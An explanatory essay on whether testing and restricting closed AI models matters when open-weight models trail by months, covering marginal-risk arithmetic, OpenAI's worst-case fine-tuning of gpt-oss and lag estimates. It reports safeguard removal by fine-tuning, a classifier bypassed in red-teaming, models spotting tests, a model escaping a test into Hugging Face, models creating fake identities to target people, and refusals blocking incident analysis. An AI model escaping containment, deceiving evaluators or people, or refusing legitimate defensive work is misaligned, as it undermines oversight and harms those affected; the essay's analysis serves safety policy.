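# Does testing and restricting closed AI models matter when comparable open-weight models exist?

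## Why open-weight models seem to make closed-model testing pointless

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies with the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Depending on the results, they sometimes delay a release or limit who can use the model and for what. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download, and these are only months behind the leading models. A person who wants to do harm can run a downloaded model without the protections a company puts around its own service. Some prominent people in computer security and computer science have therefore concluded that restricting the leading models adds little safety.

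### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model, and everyone else has to use it through someone who runs it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places the ways of releasing a model on a scale. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people can use it through an app, send it requests from their own software, or have it fine-tuned, which means trained a little further for their own purposes. In all these cases the developer keeps control of the weights, and the model counts as closed. Once the developer posts the weights for download, it is an open-weight model. People often call such models "open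 source", but *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) keeps that term for models that also come with their training data and code.

Lambert's timeline of key open-weight releases starts with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023. Nine of its ten entries since January 2025 are Chinese, and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla figures that Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

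A developer that keeps its model's weights private can combine several safeguards. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, described one example to Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. Anthropic made two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from the same base. Mythos will write a working exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break in) if a user asks for one, and Anthropic never released it to the public. Anthropic retrained Fable to refuse offensive hacking requests before releasing it publicly. It also put a classifier in front of Fable, a much simpler program that reads each prompt and cuts the connection if the request looks malicious. Stamos thinks the classifier should be harder to trick because it does not reason about what the user wants.

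The developer of a closed model can also check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw an update that causes problems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one.

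Very little of this protection remains once someone downloads a model. The user can leave out a filter that sits outside the model. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights are harder to remove, but fine-tuning can undo them. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI could defeat the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies or get the copies back. Sites that host models can take one down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier for casual users, but anyone who has saved the file can keep running it and pass it on. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading the larger gpt-oss model more than three million times a month. Even NVIDIA's *Open Weights and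 American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open weights whose signatories include Microsoft and Meta, concedes that developers cannot control weights they have released.

### What developers test for

Testers run dangerous-capability tests to find out what a malicious user could do with a model. They give it tasks that stand in for steps of a harmful project, such as finding an unknown flaw in a piece of software and writing the exploit, or talking a novice through laboratory work that a weapon-maker would need. Separately, they attack the model's refusals and filters to see whether an outsider could get past them and use the ability. Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, tested Fable's safeguards this way in 2026 and found ways past the classifier.

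Developers use test results to decide whether and how to release a model. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which typically commit the developer to a given precaution if a model crosses a given threshold of ability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with more protection that year when tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. A developer can also limit the release, as with Mythos, or delay a product launch or its own development work. Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after a security incident. Governments sometimes make the decision instead. In June 2026, after Amazon's findings, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both models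 off for every customer.

Bengio and colleagues warn that tests can miss dangerous abilities because models now more often tell tests apart from real use.

The argument so far concerns people misusing a model, but containment testing also checks whether the developer can keep the model itself within bounds during training, testing and internal use. Developers often use a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what a model can reach, to run models that can act on their own. Models have gone out of bounds in two cybersecurity tests that involved no malicious user. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of one test and into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Kent reports in *Details on Anthropic and OpenAI models reportedly creating fake ID's* that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, saw models from both companies create fake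 identities to target real people during the other.

### The redundancy argument

The case against restricting closed models can be written as five premises and a conclusion.

1. An attacker can download an open-weight model that is about as good at the harmful task as the closed one.
2. An attacker who cannot use the closed model will use the open-weight model instead.
3. The open-weight model would have arrived whatever the closed developer did.
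4. Misuse by outsiders is the only danger that testing and restraint address.
5. One developer's restraint does not change what other developers and governments do.

Therefore restricting the closed model prevents no harm. It does cost its maker sales, and it costs honest users a good tool.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a version of this argument to Hall in *Scientific American* in September 2026. Stoica doubts that American efforts to restrict powerful AI could stop capable models from spreading. Once such models are freely available, he argues, holding back American developers is unlikely to keep malicious actors elsewhere from getting comparable abilities. He also objects to leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies. His position is narrower than the full argument above, because he does not call testing pointless.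 Someone can also doubt that a restriction will prevent an ability from spreading and still think it will slow the spread.

Stamos went further, telling Hendrix that regulation of the core models is "not going to be useful because of the open weight models". He was criticizing the June order in particular, and said that other public models, including Chinese ones, could do everything Amazon got Fable to do. On the day of the interview, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Stamos put a couple of percentage points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a range of coding tasks. He guaranteed that it could do everything for which the government had pulled Fable, but he also said that nobody had yet published tests of its security abilities, so his guarantee was an expert's guess.

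Restricting closed models can hinder defenders, who need good models too. A filter that blocks an attacker can also block the person cleaning up after an attack. When Hugging Face investigated its break-in, American commercial models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model. The NVIDIA letter argues more generally that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. The slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI", quoted in Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, is a simpler version of this argument.

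This reasoning works equally well in the other direction. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. An open model that only replicates cheap, accessible abilities adds little. A closed developer can therefore justify a release by pointing to an open model that is nearly as good, while an open developer can point to a closed model already on sale. Each may be right about its own release while the absolute risk, the total expected harm, keeps rising. Bengio and colleagues make this point about successive releases, where each increase in risk can look acceptable and the sum can still be large.

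### Where the premises are open to doubt

Calling open-weight models "about as good" as closed ones is imprecise. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber abilities (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Two models can also perform similarly on coding tasks but very differently on the task an attacker cares about. Stamos calls Mythos probably the best model for finding bugs and says it is especially good at writing working exploits. Amazon did not claim to have gotten full exploit chains from Fable. Stamos would enforce written safety rules on those chains for now, but he expects Chinese open-weight models to be well past Mythos within a year. So even Stamos, the bluntest critic of the June order, thinks some capabilities are worth withholding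 for a while.

A determined and skilled attacker would presumably switch to an open-weight model. But Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and the largest open-weight models will not run on ordinary home hardware, though Stamos points out that many companies rent out access cheaply. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Yoav Artzi, whose own academic research depends on open models, still sees value in imperfect barriers, comparing a pistol left on the table with one locked in the cabinet. However, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), removing a model's refusals used to take time and deep expertise but became dramatically more accessible in early 2026.

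The premise that the open-weight model would have arrived anyway is open to question because of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that distillation can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the American ones. If that is right, selling access to a closed model helps produce its open-weight rival, and withholding the closed model would delay the rival too. Amodei has a commercial interest in saying so, but researchers can check his claim by looking for the effects of distillation.

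The fourth premise is the weakest as stated. Being able to download a Chinese model does not help keep an OpenAI model inside its sandbox. If a developer's own model might attack other people's systems during a test, the developer has a reason to test and contain it regardless of which models attackers can get elsewhere.

Recent events mostly support the sceptics' view that others will ignore the example. When Amodei and other American AI leaders called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The American and Chinese governments then agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow development. However, Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder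 to treat safety as a minor concern.

### Uplift, lead time and norm-setting

People who think testing and restraint still matter have three main replies. One is about uplift, which is how much a given model raises a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task, compared with the best alternative. If Mythos would give a moderately skilled attacker better odds than the best open-weight model does, withholding Mythos keeps that attacker's odds lower, even if the open-weight model is very capable. The difference has to be measured, and it could be close to zero for one task and large for another.

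Another reply is that open-weight models will catch up, but people can prepare during the lead time, when a dangerous ability exists in closed models but not yet in open-weight ones. Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, puts this lead at about six months. He is writing about AI systems that turn against people, and argues that if the closed models are trustworthy and the open ones are not, the closed ones have those months to warn people and help them prepare. The same reasoning applies to hacking, where defenders with early access to a model like Mythos can find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Testing is therefore useful even if restraint achieves nothing, because testing today's closed model is also a way to forecast what anyone will be able to download later.

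The last reply is that what one developer does voluntarily may become what others do, or what governments require of everyone. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He accepts that such testing would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

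## Calculating how much harm restraint prevents

Withholding a closed model only helps if some attacks that would have succeeded with it now fail. To estimate how many, suppose that *N* people a year attempt some harmful task, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. Each has a chance *p* of succeeding with unrestricted use of the closed model. Each has a lower chance *q* with the best alternative, which might be an open-weight model, a search engine or an older hacking tool. A success does an amount of harm *H*. The marginal risk of letting everyone use the closed model is then:

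*N* × (*p* − *q*) × *H*

The difference in brackets is the uplift. Restraint seldom stops all misuse, because some people trick the filters or borrow somebody else's access. If the safeguards stop a share *s* of it, the harm they prevent is:

*s* × *N* × (*p* − *q*) × *H*

This example uses invented numbers. There are 1,000 attackers a year. Each has a 0.1% chance of success with no AI, 0.4% with the best open-weight model and 1.0% with the unrestricted closed model.

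| Best alternative | Share of misuse stopped | Successes without restraint | Successes with restraint | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (0.1%) | 100% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Open model at 0.4% | 100% | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Open model at 0.4% | 90% | 10 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Open model at 1.0% | 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If safeguards stop 90% of attackers, the 900 who are blocked fall back on the open model and succeed 3.6 times in total, while the 100 who get through succeed once. The redundancy argument applies to the bottom row, where its conclusion is correct. But when the open model is good but not equal to the closed one, restraint still prevents two thirds as much harm as it did originally.

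These are yearly rates, so the harm prevented also depends on how soon the open model improves. If the open model jumps from 0.4% to 1.0% after six months, perfect restraint prevents three successes during those six months and none afterward.

The averages can also obscure which attackers benefit from the closed model. Suppose 100 of the attackers are experts who succeed 4% of the time with either model, and the other 900 are novices who never succeed with the open model. The experts would succeed four times whether or not the developer restricts the closed model, so all six successes that restraint prevents would have come from novices.

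Two other simplifications probably make restraint look less useful than it is. The first is treating *N* as fixed, when an easy, capable model might tempt people who would otherwise not have tried. The second is assuming that each attacker uses only one model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that two models with slightly different strengths can do more harm together than either can alone. If attackers with both models succeeded 1.3% of the time, withholding the closed one would prevent nine successes instead of six.

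*H* also matters, because six extra pandemics a year would do far more harm than six extra cases of petty fraud. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing an increase in risk in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks.

Real estimates of *q* usually start from a world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes estimating that baseline from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgment, and then estimating what language models add. This approach measures how much danger AI has created, as in the top row of the table. Measuring what restraint prevents today requires setting *q* to the attacker's chance of success with today's open models.

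### A framework for marginal risk

The method comes from a debate about open models. In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked how much risk the publication of a model's weights adds to what closed models and older technology already pose. That is the same subtraction with the roles reversed. They adapted six steps from threat modelling, the way computer-security specialists work out who might attack a system and how:

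1. Name the threat, the attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They then scored seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six weren't necessarily wrong, but none was enough to show that open models had increased the risk. The missing steps also help explain why researchers disagreed. For example, an open model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, which seems more alarming to someone who hasn't checked how much of it is already on the internet.

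Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the new models too, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models could run on a laptop or phone, users could tailor them to a particular person, and people had already been harmed.

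The conclusion about security flaws applied to the models of early 2024. It depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Anyone repeating the analysis would have to check both assumptions against models like Mythos.

Kapoor and colleagues also warned against assuming that a closed release is safe, since people can get around its safeguards. In the formula, that means measuring *s* rather than assuming it is 100%. They did not present the framework as a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. It leaves out the benefits of release and the downsides of holding a model back, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

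By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by its marginal risk.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI applied this reasoning in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a new model refused harmful requests, but refusal rates are a poor measure of what an attacker can do after training the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could and tested the result. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

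The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, giving it a web browser and specialist data. The data included laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted mistakes. They trained a second version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must break into a program or system to find hidden text.

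The team compared the results with those of four other models. One was o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The other three were open Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The study therefore tested both whether gpt-oss reaches High and whether it adds much to what people can already download.

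For the biology tests, OpenAI's model card and the study also give scores from human experts:

| Test | Task | Expert score | Biology-trained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published lab protocol | 54% (median expert 42%) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% | Below |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on hands-on know-how | 80% (experts' most common answers) | Below |
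| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions on the stages of making a biological weapon | About 20% | Above |

The biology version scored lower than o3 on most of these tests. Wallace and colleagues reported that it scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge, but in the model card, o3 scored higher on that test too. On four further tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the biology version scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model.

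Its lead over the other open models was mostly small. It was level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and the differences on Gryphon Free Response were within the noise. It was clearly better than all three only on TroubleshootingBench. Without the extra training, gpt-oss scored level with or close to at least one other open model on most tests.

The security training achieved very little. On professional-level challenges, the specially trained version scored three percentage points below o3, according to the model card. In five simulated networks, where a model had to carry out a whole attack, every model scored 0% without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the security tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated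 that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws but would be risky for an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss stayed below the company's High capability threshold and was only slightly more capable in biology than existing open models, and it released the weights.

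The study supports a modest version of that conclusion. It used test scores as a proxy for the chances of success, *p* and *q*, and most of the tests used harmless tasks that resemble steps of a dangerous project. Nobody knows how many extra successful attacks correspond to a five-point increase on a troubleshooting test. The study also did not estimate the number of attackers or the harm they might do.

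The comparisons were also biased in opposite directions. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But in the biology tests they used an internal version of o3 without refusals, intended as an upper bound on what someone could get by tricking the public model. Real attackers had to deal with o3's safeguards, so this comparison makes the release of gpt-oss look less significant than it was.

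A better-equipped attacker might have made gpt-oss more capable. The team's training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The team also did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement but did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI acted on most of METR's urgent recommendations, but METR still found no clear published criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance but did not share them, so outsiders cannot check how close gpt-oss came to them.

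The baseline also changed during the study. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the biology version of gpt-oss generally better than R1-0528. After Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison, and the results supported its conclusion that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The marginal risk of gpt-oss fell because two other companies had released their models first, even though gpt-oss itself had not become safer.

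### The ratchet

If this process repeats often enough, it leads to the gradual build-up of risk that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about. In the invented example, the open model gives attackers a 0.4% chance of success, or four successes a year. If developers then release five more models, and each raises that chance by another 0.2 percentage points, every release adds two successes a year. Each developer might reasonably call its own addition small, but after the fifth release, attackers have a 1.4% chance and succeed 14 times a year.

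Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same problem. They advise developers of open models to consider absolute risk as well, because a series of releases could raise risk to a dangerous level even if no single release raises it much.

Risk can grow faster than in this example. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. That would happen if the acceptable increase were a percentage of the current risk. If the limit were 50% and each release reached it, five releases would take the example from 4 successes to about 30.

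A fixed baseline shows how much risk has accumulated across releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Its review found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant in their safety policies. In the five-step example, the last release allows two more successes a year than the previous model did, and 13 more than there would be without AI. A developer needs the first figure to decide about one release, while a government needs the second to decide whether the overall risk has become intolerable.

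Another remedy is to cap the total. A limit of ten successes a year would have allowed the first three releases and blocked the fourth. This seems harsh on the fourth developer, who is adding no more than the others did. A cap also requires estimating absolute risk, which is hard for rare catastrophes.

The right limit can change as defences change. If defenders halved every attacker's chance of success, the 14 would fall to seven. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore bases the acceptable level of capability on how well a society can withstand attacks, and advises developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed that level.

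The philosopher Jonathan Glover described a similar problem in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". A hundred bandits come upon a hundred villagers, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, rather than a whole bowl from one villager. No villager can notice the difference any one bandit makes, but all the villagers are left with nothing to eat. Glover argues that each bandit's fraction of the harm should count, even when it is too small for a victim to notice. The marginal-risk formula already counts two extra successes as two, and the ratchet starts when people treat them as zero.

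### When two developers cite each other

Reasoning from marginal risk can seem wrong even when the marginal risk really is zero. Suppose companies A and B have equally capable closed models, each giving attackers a 1.0% chance of success, while the best open model gives them 0.4%. Both companies release their models without safeguards, and attackers succeed ten times a year. Each company can truthfully say that if it had held back, attackers would have used the other's model and still succeeded ten times, so each release has a marginal risk of zero. But if both had held back, attackers would have had only the open model and succeeded four times a year, so the two releases together cause six extra successes a year.

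Derek Parfit discussed cases like this in chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, so neither shooter made a difference to whether he died. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither had acted wrongly. He argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if that act on its own makes nobody worse off. He identified the people who together cause the harm as the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. In this example, that group is the two shooters.

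Companies rarely release models at the same time, so A usually has to guess whether B will release. If A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will, A can expect its own restraint to prevent only 0.6 successes a year. B may be making the same calculation about A, in which case each company becomes more likely to release, as the other predicted. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the concern that if companies are allowed to count the systems they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

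The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* calls the idea of marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It gives the example of a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses with poor security and has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. The post implies that the laboratory should take no comfort from others doing the same work.

Marginal reasoning, correctly applied, does not let a laboratory dismiss its own risk of a leak. One laboratory's leak does not replace another's, so each adds nearly its full 1% to the total risk. A closed model becomes redundant when attackers can choose another tool instead, but this substitution does not occur with independent accidents, including a model escaping from its developer's own test.

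The argument in *marginal risk is bs* is stronger when disaster is nearly certain. One side of the discussion there suggests that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A reply gives three developers an independent 80% chance each. If that means the chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2%, and removing one developer lowers it only to 96%. That developer's marginal contribution is 3.2 percentage points, about 31 times lower than the total. A developer in this position could correctly report a small marginal risk even though catastrophe was almost certain.

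### When "someone else will" is a good reason

Parfit also gives the best defence of marginal reasoning. A hundred miners are trapped, and it takes four people to rescue them. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you do, someone else will take your place and the miners will still get out. If you counted your share of each rescue, you would join the team, because your share of the hundred lives would be 25, which is more than ten. But then only 100 people would survive instead of 110. Parfit concludes that you should save the ten, because the miners will be rescued without you.

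If attackers can already download a model that is just as good for their purposes, a developer prevents no harm by spending money and staff to keep its closed model from them. Those resources could do more good in finding and fixing software flaws. The restrictions also deprive honest users of a useful tool. A developer that imposed them anyway, just to avoid any part in the attacks, would make the world slightly worse.

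Marginal risk is also generally easier to measure than absolute risk, as Williams and colleagues explain. Researchers can compare two models on the same task without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. Williams and colleagues consider marginal reasoning sensible in general, and criticize only companies that lower their own protections because a competitor's are weak, which several safety policies allow.

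The defence depends on the alternative being settled. The replacement rescuer will turn up, and nobody is worse off for relying on that. An open-weight model that people have already downloaded is similarly settled, because its developer cannot recall it. If it gives attackers a 1.0% chance of success, closed developers can no longer prevent the six successful attacks a year that restraint used to prevent, whether they act alone or by agreement.

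A competitor's closed model is different, because its owner can still restrict it. If A and B both restricted their models, attackers would have only the 0.4% open model, and all six successes would be preventable again. A developer that argues an equally capable open model is coming anyway is relying on a forecast. Until that model arrives, restraint in the example still prevents one success every two months.

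## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The value of withholding a closed model depends on how long an equally capable open-weight model takes to arrive. Most published estimates of this lag fall between three and ten months. They differ partly because open-weight models trail by less on some tasks than on others, and partly because researchers measure the lag differently.

### Counting the months

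*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), one of the newest estimates, puts open-weight models about three months behind closed ones as of December 3, 2026. It uses an index from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The best open-weight model that day was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level, Claude Fable 5.1, had come out 93 days earlier.

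In general, if *O(t)* is the best open-weight score on day *t*, then:

gap on day *t* = *t* − (first day on which a closed model scored at least *O(t)*)

The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. It was only 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro. Release-day figures therefore make the gap look smaller than averages over several months do. Raschka's release-day figures include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

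Closed models also improve in jumps, so a small difference in score can change the gap by months. Suppose one closed model scores 100 in January and the next scores 120 in May. An open-weight model that scores 101 in June is one month behind, because the May model was the first closed model to score at least that high. If it had scored 100, it would have been five months behind.

This method dates the closed model that today's best open-weight model has caught up with, but a developer deciding whether to withhold a new model wants to know how long that new model will stay ahead. On December 3 the best closed model was Fable 5.2, with 368 points, 31 more than K3.1 Pro. Its lead will end when an open-weight model scores 368, and nobody knows yet when that will be. The 93 days are a reasonable first guess at the length of that lead only if open-weight developers keep trailing by the same amount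 of time.

Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If they did, the true gap is longer than the measured one. When a company withholds its best model, open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

### Averages across many tests

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by three months on average. In May 2026, it estimated an average of four months for the year so far. Both figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score.

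The four-month estimate depends on a generous rule. Because index scores have a margin of error, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random redraws of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the redraws. Under this rule, noisier scores make the gap look shorter. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.7, well within that range. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average gap rose to six months.

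The gap in points suggests a similar lag. The best open-weight model was 8 points behind on average, and Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, closed models take nearly seven months to gain 8 points.

The gap also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. In a 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, researchers measured how long it took an open-weight model to pass a score threshold, usually a multiple of 5%, after a closed model first did. They made about 110 such measurements. The latest gap was four to six months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on the eight with private questions.

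The most likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them to public tests more than closed developers do. They may fail to filter test questions out of the training data, or keep adjusting a model until its benchmark scores go up. Either practice raises scores more than it improves performance on unfamiliar tasks. Epoch AI suspects the same thing and warns that its index may therefore understate the gap.

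But some of the difference may come from how researchers run private tests. To keep the questions secret, they often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and these hosts sometimes set a model up badly. Some closed developers have also had access to supposedly private material, as OpenAI had with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Both problems make open-weight models look further behind than they are. The gap may therefore be shorter than eight to ten months for the abilities those benchmarks test. It could still be longer for ordinary work, because the big closed developers get more feedback from business customers, but that comparison didn't measure the gap in ordinary work.

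It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking. In the 17-benchmark comparison, it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. Mozilla supports open-weight models, and its report *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is more favourable to them. On September 1 they were five points behind on Epoch AI's index, down from the earlier average of eight. Mozilla also used METR's data on the longest tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need. Open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, so closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. But task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months.

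A similar forecast has already failed. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) used the trend on one Artificial Analysis index to project that the gap would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin did not take the forecast very seriously, because the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka found a gap of 93 days on a related index.

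### Where GLM-5.2 was close and where it was not

Stamos vouched for GLM-5.2 in June, before anyone had published tests of its hacking abilities. Three weeks later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published such tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The assessment also covers software engineering, science and mathematics, so readers can compare this open-weight model with the leading closed ones in each area. Mythos Preview in the table is the early version of Mythos that Anthropic showed to selected users in April.

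| Task | Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn known flaws into exploits | ExploitBench | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| Solve difficult security puzzles | CTF-Archive | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |
| Rewrite programs in another language | PortBench | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
| Fix reported software bugs | SWE-Bench Verified | 75% | 87% | 81% | 90% |
| Answer science olympiad questions | FrontierScience | 75% | 80% | 79% | 83% |
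| Answer graduate-level science questions | GPQA Diamond | 91% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Solve school competition mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

On these tests, GLM-5.2 is comparable to the best closed models in mathematics and graduate-level science. But every model scored above 90%, which left little room for a stronger model to score higher. The gap was much larger in writing exploits, where Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high. CAISI had seen a similar pattern the year before, when DeepSeek's best model lagged furthest in software engineering and cyber tasks, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

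The two software tests also illustrate the problem with public benchmarks. GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 14 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 38 points on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. The tasks also differ, so secrecy may not explain the whole gap. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

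To turn such scores into dates, CAISI used a statistical method from educational testing. Each model *i* gets one ability level, *θᵢ*, and each task *j* gets one difficulty level, *δⱼ*. The chance that the model solves the task is then:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

CAISI estimated models' ability levels by finding the ones that best fitted their benchmark results. It used 35 models and 15 benchmarks for the overall ranking, and a separate set of cyber benchmarks for hacking. GLM-5.2's overall level was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its hacking level was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. A single level doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are, though. A model that is excellent at mathematics but mediocre at rewriting programs can get the same overall level as one that is fairly good at both.

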